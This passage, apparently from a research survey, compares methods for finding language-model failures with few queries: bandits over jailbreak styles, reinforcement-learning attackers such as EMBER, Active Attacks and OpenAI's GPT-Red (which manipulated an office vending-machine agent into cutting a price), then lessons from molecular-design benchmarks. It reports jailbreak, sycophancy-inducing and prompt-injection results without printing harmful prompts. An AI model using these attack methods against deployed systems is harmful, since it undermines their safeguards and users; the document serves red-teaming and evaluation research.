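They also compared their method with AutoBencher, an earlier system that builds difficult tests from Wikipedia. With the same number of questions, eight models had an average error rate of 38% on the new method's questions and 30% on AutoBencher's. Song and colleagues also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, but that ratio compares failed tasks for one method with marked paragraphs for the other.

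The share of the cost spent on target queries depends heavily on the target model. For GPT-4o-mini, writing the questions cost $28.24 and answering them cost $0.35. For DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, writing cost $28.16 and answering cost $48.36.

Stochastic error ascent has no measure of uncertainty, so it never chooses a paragraph to explore a part of Wikipedia it has rarely sampled. If the first 40 paragraphs include one on tennis that the target gets wrong, the search will move on to other tennis paragraphs. It is unlikely to reach chemistry unless the first round also included a chemistry paragraph. A run covers at most 800 paragraphs, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the starting set limits what the search finds.

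### Bandits over styles and instructions

Sometimes the tester only has to choose among a few general approaches, such as anger, flattery or a claim of first-hand experience. A *bandit* method tracks how often each option has worked and divides its queries between the best option so far and those it has hardly tried. With so few options, it needs no embeddings. The simplest version, ε-greedy, picks a random option with a small probability ε and otherwise uses the best one so far.

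*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo et al., 2025) uses a bandit to choose among ten attack styles. Each style has its own small set of weights, added to a language model and trained by reinforcement learning to write unsafe prompts in that style. A safety classifier scored the prompts during training, so training used no queries to the target model.

With up to 20 queries per request, Red-Bandit using an upper confidence bound succeeded on 85.0% of HarmBench requests to Llama 2 7B. With up to ten, it succeeded on 65.5%. PAIR succeeded on 7.5%, but it had no specially trained attacker, so the gap says little about the bandit. A separate test on Llama 3.1 8B isolates the bandit's contribution, measured by success on the first attempt at each request:

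| | Random choice of style | Bandit's choice of style |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| With reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit added 12 points to the untrained attacker but only three to the trained one. The test set had 104 requests, so three points is a difference of three requests.

A bandit also has to use queries to find out what works. Against GPT-4o, the upper-confidence-bound version succeeded on 29.8% of requests at the first attempt, compared with 48.2% for Atoxia, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning. With ten attempts, the bandit reached 93.3% and Atoxia reached 82.4%. The judge used for these rates only checks for refusal phrases, so it probably counted many harmless replies as successes.

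Ziakas and colleagues suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a model's weaknesses, but in their results those choices depended on the selection rule. For GPT-4o, the upper confidence bound chose historical scenarios most often, while ε-greedy chose slang. The two rules agreed on the most common style for only one of the four models. A bandit can settle on a style after a few early successes. This is reasonable when the goal is to find failures, but it is poor evidence that other styles work less well. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 20% one takes roughly 290 queries per style at conventional levels of statistical confidence.

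With a huge number of options, the bandit has to generalize between them. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* combines 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 tactics into about 672 million pairs. In each trial, the program picks 500 pairs at random, and a small neural network predicts each pair's success and uncertainty from its embeddings. The program uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random score from each predicted distribution and chooses the pair with the highest score. In the earlier example with two prompts, expected improvement always chose the uncertain one, whereas Thompson sampling would choose it about 31% of the time.

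The table shows the results of 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B. The two bandits differ in a setting that controls how much they explore.

| | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Bandit, more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Bandit, less exploration | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

The bandit that explored less had five times as many successes as random choice but covered only 22% more requests. The bandit that explored more had far fewer successes but covered 53% more requests than random choice, so a tester who wants many kinds of failure would prefer it.

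What a bandit learns on one model can carry over to another. After 10,000 trials on Mistral-7B, the less exploratory bandit succeeded on 25.4% of attempts against Llama-3-70B without further training, compared with 8.8% for random pairs. Training directly on Llama-3-70B raised the success rate to 45.0%. A tester could therefore do the early exploration on a cheaper model.

### When the predictions mislead

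All of these methods except a bandit with a few fixed options depend on embeddings that help predict failure. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested this in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, using 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. They sampled five responses to each prompt from Qwen 2.5 7B and kept the 4,923 prompts that produced no failures. They then ranked these by predicted risk, using embeddings and simple text features. In a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, 40.8% of prompts in the top-ranked tenth produced at least one failure, compared with 16.0% of the whole group. For Gemma 3n E4B, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%.

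Embeddings therefore helped, but only by a factor of about two. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did nearly as well as the trained program, which supports the simpler approach of Song and colleagues. Song and colleagues trained a small model to predict which paragraphs a target model would get wrong, and its predictions were right less than 70% of the time.

One likely reason is that embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic. Two messages about the same tennis final will have similar embeddings even if one politely asks for a source and the other insists on a false winner. Adding a feature more closely tied to the cause of the failure can help a lot. On another pool of machine-written questions, Lee and colleagues' pool search succeeded on 11.4% of queries using embeddings alone and on 52.5% when the surrogate also had each input's offensiveness score. The choice of embedding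 also matters. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition*, the bandit learned faster with embeddings from a model trained to place similar sentences close together than with embeddings from a general language model.

Results from other models can also make estimates less accurate. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues used ProEval to estimate average performance, a badly matched source model increased the error up to 100-fold. Without any earlier results on the benchmark, ProEval with ordinary embeddings was less accurate than random sampling on three of nine datasets. A tester can check for this problem with little extra work by hiding some of the early results from the surrogate and seeing whether it ranks them better than chance.

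Random variation in the responses makes each query less informative. In the stadium message example, suppose the random variation in a single score is as large as the surrogate's initial uncertainty. The prediction for the close paraphrase then rises only to 0.24 instead of 0.37, and its standard deviation falls only to 0.31 instead of 0.17. A surrogate that ignores this variation will be too confident, and a lucky high score will set *b* too high. BlenderBot-3B and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran without random sampling in these experiments, so the results probably overstate how well the methods work on a target whose answers vary.

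Consistent mistakes by the judge are more damaging than random ones. If a judge counts every apology as a failure, the surrogate learns which prompts produce apologies and steers the search toward similar prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater found that their judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of 200 responses. Lee and colleagues suggest raising the score a response needs to count as a failure, or including some human ratings during the search.

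Even a perfect surrogate can't find a failure that isn't in the pool. Random choice from the casual-chat pool succeeded 1.1% of the time, which implies about 1,300 failures among its 116,000 messages. A pool search making 20,000 queries could therefore succeed on at most about 6.4% of them, and the 4.3% in the table is two-thirds of that maximum. Edit-based search found about 8,800 failures because it could test prompts outside the pool, but replacing three words still leaves a prompt close to the original. If the pool contains only polite trivia questions, neither method is likely to discover that the target gives way to an angry user. Having a language model write the new prompts, as ProEval does, lets a surrogate-guided search test prompts that differ much more from those in the pool.

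## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A surrogate predicts which inputs will make the target fail, but another program has to write them. Reinforcement learning trains that program, which is called the policy. Training takes thousands of target queries or more, so the method's sample efficiency depends heavily on how useful the policy is after training.

Perez and colleagues described the basic setup in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote test inputs, the target replied, and a classifier flagged the harmful replies. In some versions, the classifier's scores were used as rewards to train the first model. Newer systems keep this setup but use different training algorithms, and some look for harmless failures or hold whole conversations with the target.

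### The training loop

Many recent systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a close variant. In the tennis example, one round of training works like this:

1. The policy reads its instructions and the conversation so far, and writes a group of eight objections to the answer "Djokovic".
2. The tester sends each objection to the target in a separate copy of the conversation.
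3. The judge gives each response a reward *r*, which is 1 if the target gives up its answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The program compares each reward with the group's average and changes the policy's weights accordingly.

The size of the change depends on the *advantage* of each objection:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / σ

Here *r̄* and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of the eight objections succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful objection has an advantage of 1.73 and each unsuccessful one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the words of the successful objections more likely and those of the others less likely.

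Every word in an objection gets the same advantage, so the advantage doesn't show which words made the objection good or bad. Over many groups, words that don't matter appear about equally often in good and bad objections, so their effects roughly cancel out, while words that help become steadily more likely.

The calculation uses only the judge's rewards, so it works with query access to the target.

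### Rare failures give the policy little to learn from

If all eight objections fail to move the target, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The tester has spent eight queries and the policy has learned nothing. With a 1% success rate, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

If 1% of attacks succeed, it takes an average of 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 queries, to get one that contains a success the policy can learn from. Random sampling finds its first failure in about the same number of queries, so training has no advantage at this stage. Larger groups don't help, because a group of 32 contains a success 27.5% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a group of eight, but uses four times as many queries. If the success rate is 0.1%, getting a useful group of eight takes about 1,000 queries.

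Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this in three training runs with groups of 16 attacks. At first, about 4% of attacks succeeded and only 39% of groups gave the policy anything to learn from. By the end, 40% of attacks succeeded and 89% of groups were useful. Training therefore speeds up as more attacks succeed, but it may never start to improve the policy if successes are too rare. It also slows down if nearly every attack succeeds, because the policy learns nothing from a group whose attacks all succeed or all fail.

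### Warm starts, graded rewards and curricula

The easiest way to raise the initial success rate is to state the goal in the policy's instructions. Huang and colleagues, whose policy wrote the objections in the tennis conversation, tested this on Mistral 7B. After training, the policy succeeded about 40% of the time when its instructions stated the goal, compared with less than 10% when it had to work out the goal from the rewards alone.

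A *warm start* goes further and trains the policy on known failures before reinforcement learning begins. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, with a policy that writes questions about photographs. The target was a small model that answers questions about images, and a third model checked both the questions and the answers. The target failed 50.7% of the valid questions with a warm start and 47.6% without one. The warm-started policy's questions were more varied by a measure based on embeddings, but they tested 109 different skills instead of 126. Training on known failures seems to have helped the policy succeed but narrowed the set of skills it tested.

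*Graded rewards* let the policy learn from near misses, even weak ones. Suppose one of the eight tennis objections gets a wavering answer that scores 0.4 and the others score 0. That objection has an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone complete success would have, because the formula divides by the standard deviation.

The policy may get better at producing near misses that don't lead to real failures. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues rewarded policies partly for making the target reproduce a specified harmful sentence. The one-turn policies did this in 94% of cases on average, but a judge that read the responses found real harm in only 77%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 91% and 60%. Sometimes the target repeated the sentence in order to condemn it.

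A *curriculum* starts with easy tasks or a weak target and makes them harder as the policy improves. This keeps the success rate away from 0% and 100%, where the policy learns nothing because every attempt in a group has the same outcome.

### What EMBER found in conversations

Huang and colleagues call their method EMBER. They compared it with other ways of finding failures in conversations, which they sort into three families by how each one uses the target:

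- *Prior knowledge:* the tester writes the inputs without querying the target, or has a language model write them.
- *Offline interaction:* the method learns from the target's responses to inputs that it didn't choose, such as a collection of ordinary conversations.
- *Online interaction:* the method sends its own inputs to the target and learns from the results, as EMBER does.

The experiments used three tasks. In *self-affirmation*, the policy has to make the target take back a correct answer, starting from one of 73 conversations. In *inference memory*, it has to make the target forget something the user said earlier, starting from one of 20 conversations. For example, one user had mentioned a shellfish allergy, but when the policy asked for easy seafood dishes to make at home, Qwen3-8B suggested garlic butter shrimp. The third task, *jailbreaking*, used 574 harmful sentences.

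The table shows success rates averaged over five open models. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a model smaller than any of the targets.

| Method | Self-affirmation | Inference memory | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark | 4% | 25% | not tested |
| Untrained policy | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Offline training | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| EMBER, one turn | 42% | 15% | 77% |
| EMBER, two turns | 39% | 19% | 35% |
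| EMBER, better version for each target | 45% | 19% | 77% |

Huang and colleagues report the last row as their main result and say it took a few thousand queries. But a tester doesn't know in advance whether one turn or two will work better on a given target, and training both versions would take more queries than training one.

EMBER's advantage was clear on self-affirmation and jailbreaking. On inference memory, the existing benchmark did better on average, but only because of the three smaller targets. On the two largest, the benchmark found failures in 5% of cases, while two-turn EMBER found them in 13% and 16%. With only 20 conversations, a single case changes the rate by five percentage points.

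The comparison with the untrained policy is somewhat unfair because it doesn't count the queries used in training. One-turn training on self-affirmation used 32 attempts at each of 73 conversations, three times over, for a total of about 7,000. Best-of-N could have used the same budget to try 96 messages in each conversation. Huang and colleagues compare the success rate per message after training, which shows how much the policy improved but not whether training was the best use of those queries.

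Two other features of the self-affirmation test favor EMBER. The policy trained on the same 73 conversations that Huang and colleagues used to test it, and its reward came from the target's token probabilities, which many testers can't see. The overlap between training and test conversations is probably a modest problem, because policies trained on a single conversation still succeeded on about 30% of the full set.

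### More turns and a written strategy

EMBER trains on two-turn conversations in which the policy and target alternate messages, and it gives each whole conversation one reward. Trying 32 follow-ups to each of 32 first messages would produce 1,024 conversations per group, so EMBER instead generates 32 first messages and continues each one only once. It also penalizes repeated wording, because early versions of the policy sent the same message twice.

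Huang and colleagues trained policies with one, two and three turns on Mistral 7B, and both the success rate and the number of successes per query fell as the number of turns rose. Longer conversations use more queries, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which message led to the result. The untrained policy also tends to try to elicit the failure immediately, so it rarely tries a first message that would make the second more likely to succeed.

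Even so, some failures appear only in later turns. Two turns worked better than one for three of the five targets on self-affirmation and for all five on inference memory.

The largest improvement came from asking the policy to write a short strategy, such as "Challenge the answer", before each message. On Mistral 7B, this raised the success rate from about 40% to almost 80%. Choosing among a few broad strategies is easier than choosing among all possible messages, and the policy can try a new approach by changing a few words. The size of the gain is uncertain because the one-turn policy in the main experiment also wrote strategies but reached only 58% on the same target. Adding example strategies to the instructions made no difference. A larger policy did not help either. Qwen3-8B averaged 49% on three targets, and Qwen3-4B averaged 52%.

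### Investigator agents and old conversations

The offline alternative to EMBER comes from work on *investigator agents*, language models trained to find inputs that produce a behavior the tester describes. Li and colleagues developed the approach in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025). The tester first collects many prompts, records the target's responses and trains the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. Given the sentence "Alexander Zverev won the 2021 Australian Open", the investigator then writes a prompt that might have produced it.

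Li and colleagues follow the reverse-prediction stage with training on preferences between prompts. Huang and colleagues reproduced only the reverse-prediction stage, so their offline results probably understate what a full investigator agent can do. They trained one investigator for each target on 140,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The resulting success rate was 10%, using about 20 times as many conversations as there were attempts in EMBER's one-turn training on self-affirmation.

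The investigator failed completely on inference memory. It can learn to produce only behavior that appears in its data, and ordinary conversations may contain few clear examples of a model forgetting a user's preference.

### Why policies settle on one pattern

EMBER's policies became good at producing failures, but their failures lost variety. After one-turn training, the self-affirmation messages exploited only one weakness in each target model, and that weakness differed between models. Every message to Qwen3-8B followed one template, which accused the model of mixing things up and told it to acknowledge its mistake. Every message to Llama 3.1 8B flatly said that the answer was wrong and demanded an admission. Every message to Mistral 7B calmly stated a different answer as fact.

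Training an attacker to maximize reward favors the single most successful pattern. If one pattern succeeds 52% of the time and another 40%, any mixture of the two has a lower average reward than the first alone, so a policy that maximizes reward will eventually drop the second. A tester who counts at most three failures from each mode may count thousands of successes with one pattern as no more than three failures.

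In Tava's three runs, the attacks gradually became more successful but less varied. The reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. Over 24 updates, success on the first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, while the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request fell to between 61% and 63% of its original value. In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied at first, so a short trial might not have revealed the later loss of variety.

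In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause by changing parts of the training. The table shows how much of the original variety remained.

| Training setup | After 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 50% | 52% |
| Target retrained regularly to resist attacks | 89% | 55% |
| Retrained target, policy learns at half speed | 100% | 71% |

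Retraining the target delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Slower learning also helped, though partly because the policy had become less successful. Tava ruled out the program's method of selecting training attacks as a cause of the decline, and found that longer attacks explained only part of it.

The remaining explanation is the reward. From the first update onward, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 14 percentage points more often than other new attacks. Rewarding only success would therefore keep pushing the policy toward a smaller group of attacks.

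The policy also largely stopped generating some kinds of attack that still worked. Late in training against the fixed target, between 80% and 92% of its attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 47% for attacks with other openings.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Tava ran each setup only once and never changed the reward. Two runs already differed by the second update, when their configurations were still identical, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

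### Rewarding variety

In their experiments with photographs, Jain and colleagues added two *novelty bonuses* to the reward. One is larger when a question's embedding is far from those of earlier failures on the same photograph. The other shrinks as more questions start with the same two words, so the tenth question that begins "How many" gets a tenth of the bonus that the first one got.

| Reward | Valid questions the target failed | Skills tested |
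|---|---|---|
| Success only | 66.7% | 108 |
| Success and distance from earlier failures | 56.5% | 118 |
| Success and both bonuses | 47.6% | 126 |

All three rewards included a penalty for invalid questions. The untrained policy tested 109 skills, with a failure rate of 32.2%. Training for success alone raised the failure rate but left the number of skills about the same. The policy trained with both bonuses covered 18 more skills than the one trained for success alone, but its failure rate was almost 20 points lower. It still beat the best method without reinforcement learning, a two-step prompting strategy with a failure rate of 39.9%.

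A policy can exploit novelty bonuses too. When Jain and colleagues based the second bonus on only the first word of each question, the policy changed that word and kept the rest of the template.

Another remedy changes the goal of training. A generative flow network, or *GFlowNet*, learns to sample inputs in proportion to a reward instead of always choosing the best. In the version that Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, use, the probability of writing input *x* should be

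*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

Here *p*₀(*x*) is the probability that the original language model would write *x*, *r*(*x*) is the judge's average score, and β controls how strongly the policy favors high scores. Suppose the original model is equally likely to use the pattern that succeeds 52% of the time and the one that succeeds 40% of the time. With β = 0.1, the trained policy uses the better pattern for 77% of its messages and the other for 23%.

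GFlowNets can also reduce the number of queries needed. Their training rule applies to any input with a known score, including one written by an earlier version of the policy. The attacker can therefore store old results and learn from them repeatedly, while GRPO normally needs new results for each update.

With either remedy, the policy can still collapse to a narrow range of prompts, because it only learns about inputs it has tried. Yun and colleagues found that a policy with a novelty bonus kept generating prompts about weaknesses in computer networks, and a GFlowNet kept generating prompts about how to find someone's home address. The prompts' embeddings were fairly varied, but the prompts fell into very few categories of harm.

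### Active Attacks

Yun and colleagues deal with this by repairing the target during the search. Their method, Active Attacks, repeats four steps:

1. Train a GFlowNet policy against the target for 1,000 steps and save the successful prompts.
2. Train the target to refuse those prompts, so that they no longer earn a reward.
3. Reset the policy to its starting weights and clear its stored results.
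4. Start again with the repaired target.

Each round removes the easiest remaining failures, so the next policy has to find others. In the main experiments, variety stopped increasing after about five rounds.

To measure coverage, Yun and colleagues trained fresh copies of four small targets on 1,024 prompts from each method, then attacked them with prompts from all the methods. Targets trained on prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet resisted 91.0% of attacks on average, and those trained on prompts from Active Attacks resisted 99.7%. Active Attacks had found many failures that the ordinary GFlowNet missed, since 31% of its prompts still worked on a target trained against the ordinary GFlowNet, while only 0.07% of the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts worked on a target trained against Active Attacks.

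Some of this variety may come from the judge's mistakes, since a search that keeps moving away from known failures will eventually find those as well. One published example of a successful attack is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the judge flagged as specialized medical advice.

Repairing the target added only 6% to the training time, but it requires the target's weights, so a tester with only query access can't use the method directly. A novelty bonus that lowers the reward for known failures has a similar purpose, though. The search also used many prompts, up to 640,000 (5,000 steps with 128 prompts each).

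### GPT-Red and self-play

GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, also faces targets that improve. Wallace and colleagues trained it by *self-play*, in which attacker and target learn at the same time. In each task, the attacker gets a goal and control over a limited piece of text, such as one search result that an AI agent will read. It can query the target and revise its text before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the final version succeeds within the task's limits. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original job.

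Training the attacker and the target together creates a curriculum automatically. When the target learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker's success rate dips until it finds another. More complicated attacks appeared only later in training.

With a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many targets with different weaknesses. In an experiment with nine fixed targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each one. Tava's results also support using many targets, since retraining a single target only delayed the collapse. But Wallace and colleagues judged GPT-Red's variety mainly by reading its attacks, so it is unclear how much of the problem they solved.

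GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 is a good baseline for measuring the value of training. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, taken from the 2025 contest on hidden instructions. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries to the target. It also tended to make more queries, so its lead in ordinary use comes from both better attacks and more attempts.

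Training helped most on difficult tasks. In ten other new scenarios, both models tried to make a coding agent leak data. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks with the same number of tokens.

GPT-Red also worked outside these tests. It practiced on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Attacks saved from its training also worked on GPT models that it hadn't trained against, and they succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the older ones. Most of these targets were OpenAI's models, so it is less clear how well GPT-Red would do against models from other developers.

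### How far the cost of training can be spread

Comparisons at equal query counts leave out the computation used to train the attacker. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Whether such training is worthwhile depends on how often the tester can reuse the policy and whether each use reveals something new.

Reusing a policy on the same target and task is easy but often pointless. EMBER's self-affirmation policy can write thousands more objections, but nearly all will follow the same pattern. Training several policies on different conversations gives more variety, since Huang and colleagues found that policies trained on single conversations settled on different patterns. But each extra policy needs its own training queries, and some of the patterns rarely worked.

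Huang and colleagues estimate that offline training could become competitive with more than 100 tasks, because one investigator can serve all of them while EMBER needs a new policy for each. At 100 tasks, the 140,000 conversations come to 1,400 per task, which is fewer than EMBER needs, but the investigator's success rates were also much lower.

A policy trained on one target sometimes works on another. Of EMBER's three self-affirmation policies, each trained on a different target, the one trained on Llama 3.1 8B transferred best and the one trained on Mistral 7B transferred worst. The policies ranked in the opposite order on their own targets, which suggests that those best adapted to one model's quirks transfer least well.

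GPT-Red is the strongest case for reusing a trained attacker, because Wallace and colleagues trained it on many goals and targets, and it can adapt to a new target by querying that target. But GPT-Red becomes less useful when developers train models on its successful attacks. After OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts in a copy of the contest scenarios. At that rate, a new attacker would have few successes to learn from, which is the same problem that makes training slow to start.

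## What benchmarks for molecular design found under a fixed budget

Most comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own method with a target, judge and query budget they chose. Chemists had the same problem with software that designs molecules. In 2022, one group re-tested 25 methods under the same fixed budget, and several respected ones did badly. Within two years, other researchers showed that some of the new rankings were also misleading.

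A chemist might want a molecule that binds to one protein, leaves similar proteins alone and isn't too hard to make. There are perhaps 10⁶⁰ molecules to choose from, and a laboratory may be able to make and test only a few dozen. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of text, so this is a search over text in which few candidates can be scored, much like the search for a model's failures. The scoring function, called the *oracle*, corresponds to the target and judge together in failure search. The search methods also come from the same four families.

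The benchmark oracles give a molecule the same score every time, but a language model's responses to the same prompt usually vary. Chemists also often want a few excellent molecules, while testers want examples of many different failures. The chemistry benchmarks are therefore more useful for learning how comparisons of search methods go wrong than for predicting which method will find the most failure modes.

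### The PMO benchmark

*Sample Efficiency Matters* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the practical molecular optimization (PMO) benchmark. Earlier papers often didn't report how many times a method called the oracle, although the number varied by orders of magnitude. Some used scores that were too easy to raise, and some reported only one run of a method whose results depended heavily on chance.

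PMO has 23 tasks, each with a program that scores molecules from 0 to 1. *Rediscovery* tasks reward similarity to a known drug, such as the painkiller celecoxib. *Isomer* tasks reward molecules with a specified number of each kind of atom. Three tasks use machine-learning models that predict activity against a protein, and many of the others combine several properties. Each method had five runs on each task, with up to 10,000 oracle calls per run. Scores used to train a surrogate counted toward the 10,000 calls. Methods that needed a database of molecules all used the same one, which had about 250,000 structures.

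Gao and colleagues tuned most of the methods on two of the 23 tasks, running each setting three times per task. Testing one setting this way can take 60,000 oracle calls, which don't count toward the limit of 10,000 per run.

To measure sample efficiency, they used the area under a curve, or AUC. Let *a*(*t*) be the average of the ten highest scores found in the first *t* calls, and let *B* be the budget. Then

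AUC = (1/*B*) Σₜ *a*(*t*), for *t* from 1 to *B*

This is the average height of the curve over the whole run, so a method scores higher if it finds good molecules early. Suppose one method's top-ten average climbs steadily from 0 to 0.7 over the first 1,000 calls and then stops improving. A second method's average climbs steadily from 0 to 0.9 over the first 6,000 calls and then stops improving. The second method ends with better molecules but has a lower AUC, 0.63 compared with 0.665. The overall PMO score is the sum of the AUCs for all 23 tasks, so the maximum is 23.

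### Older methods came out ahead

The table shows four of the five best methods, with their overall scores and their results on two contrasting tasks.

| Method | Type of search | All 23 tasks | Celecoxib rediscovery | Harder isomer task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINVENT | Reinforcement learning | 14.196 | 0.713 | 0.642 |
| Graph GA | Genetic algorithm on molecular graphs | 13.751 | 0.630 | 0.719 |
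| GP BO | Bayesian optimization | 13.156 | 0.723 | 0.469 |
| STONED | Genetic algorithm on text | 13.024 | 0.382 | 0.805 |

REINVENT dates from 2017 and Graph GA from 2019, and papers on newer methods had rarely included either as a baseline. Many of those newer methods did worse, and six ranked below random screening, which draws molecules from the database without learning from their scores. Some had been designed for other purposes, such as making sure that every string describes a valid molecule, so a low rank doesn't make them useless. But a paper that compared only the newest methods could have reported progress when there was none.

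The rankings also depended on the metric. A language model that repeatedly retrains on its best molecules had a reputation for matching Graph GA. Gao and colleagues ranked it second by the best molecule found but sixth by AUC, because it needed many more calls to find molecules that good.

No method was best on every task. Genetic algorithms that edit text did well on isomer tasks, where each atom contributes separately to the score, but much worse at rediscovering drugs. Such differences between tasks explain why Bayesian optimization had a lower total score than Graph GA, even though it won on 12 of the 23 tasks, lost on ten and tied on one. It lost by a combined 0.80 points on the four tasks with isomer-type scores, more than the overall gap of 0.595, so it would have had the higher total without them.

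Gao and colleagues also found that the settings recommended in a method's original paper were never the best for PMO. REINVENT, for example, needed a much larger value for the setting that controls how strongly scores influence its training. The original developers weren't working with a limit of 10,000 calls, so their settings may have been right for their own purposes.

### How one lucky run can affect a ranking

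The task *valsartan_smarts* rewards molecules that contain a particular substructure and meet several other conditions. REINVENT averaged 0.178 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.358. The other nine methods in the top ten scored zero.

A standard deviation twice the average suggests that REINVENT succeeded in one run out of five. One run at 0.89 and four at zero would give an average of 0.178 and a standard deviation of 0.356, almost exactly as reported. Two equal successes with the same five-run average would give a standard deviation of only 0.218. The published table doesn't list the individual runs, so this is an inference.

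Later work by Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), *Oracle-Budgeted Molecular Optimization with Short-Term Graph Memory*, supports this. They found that a run on this task either discovers the substructure and scores close to 1 or misses it and scores close to 0. REINVENT discovered it in only some of their runs. For this reason, they left the task out of their main averages and reported its results separately.

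REINVENT's one success in five runs gives only a very rough estimate of its success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 72%. Each additional success would have raised its overall PMO score by about 0.18, so chance alone could have changed its total by several tenths of a point. Searches for rare failures have the same problem, and an average over a few runs can hide that most of the runs found nothing.

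### Better settings for old methods

The methods in PMO had been tuned, but not always well. PMO's genetic algorithms produced about 100 molecules per generation, which allowed only about 100 generations in 10,000 calls. *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) tested a version that produced five molecules per generation, which allowed about 2,000 generations, but was otherwise very similar to Graph GA. This version scored 14.708, higher than all 25 methods in the original comparison.

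"Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation" attributes its genetic algorithm's win over PMO's baselines mostly to poor tuning of those baselines, and doesn't conclude that genetic algorithms are especially good. It also treats the result as a sign of how little newer methods had achieved. It proposes that reviewers apply a *GA criterion*, which says a new method should have some clear advantage over a genetic algorithm. The advantage can be better results or a way around some limitation of randomly changing known molecules.

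The new score also has weaknesses. If REINVENT had succeeded in four of its five runs on *valsartan_smarts*, its total would have been about 14.73, slightly higher than the improved genetic algorithm's. Searching with small generations also takes longer when the oracle is slow, because fewer calls can run at once.

A year later, the same researchers identified three likely faults in PMO's version of Bayesian optimization and corrected them in *Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design* (Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2024).

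| Part of the method | PMO's version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Expected spread of scores | Estimated from the starting molecules | Set to 1 |
| Description of a molecule | Which small structures it contains | How many of each it contains |
| Candidates considered for each one tested | About 6 | About 1,000 |

Most of the starting molecules had poor scores, so PMO's surrogate probably learned to predict only small differences between molecules and estimated little gain from exploring. It also described molecules by the small structures they contain, which are the same in a short chain of carbon atoms and a long one. It therefore treated the two chains as identical and was too confident about molecules it had never tested. Even a good surrogate would have had little chance to be useful with only six candidates to choose from.

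The corrected version scored 16.303, more than three points above PMO's version and higher than any earlier result Tripp and Hernández-Lobato knew of. On the harder isomer task, the AUC rose from 0.469 to 0.828.

The result shows that PMO had underestimated Bayesian optimization, but it doesn't show which correction mattered most, because the researchers made them all at once and also reduced the number of molecules tested per round to one. To save computation, they ran Bayesian optimization for only about 1,000 calls. According to the main text, they then chose the other 9,000 molecules by the surrogate's predicted scores, but according to the appendix, they chose them at random. If the appendix is right, nearly all of the score came from the first tenth of the budget. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato call the work a limited pilot study and don't claim that avoiding these faults will always be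 enough.

Reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimization have each come first in separate comparisons that used the same 23 tasks and the same number of calls. The effort put into tuning each method mattered at least as much as the type of method.

### Smaller budgets and different accounts

Most drug projects can afford far fewer than 10,000 laboratory tests, so recent papers often use smaller budgets. PMO-1K, a common version of the benchmark, allows 1,000 calls. *MolLIBRA* (2026) uses 22 of the 23 tasks with this budget and includes the corrected Bayesian optimizer among its baselines.

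A smaller budget can reverse the ranking of methods. Yang, Ling and colleagues ran four existing methods and calculated each one's average AUC over 22 tasks at two budgets.

| Method | Average AUC at 1,000 calls | Average AUC at 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GenMol | 0.537 | 0.603 |
| InVirtuoGen | 0.450 | 0.621 |
| Graph GA | 0.439 | 0.652 |
| REINVENT | 0.419 | 0.686 |

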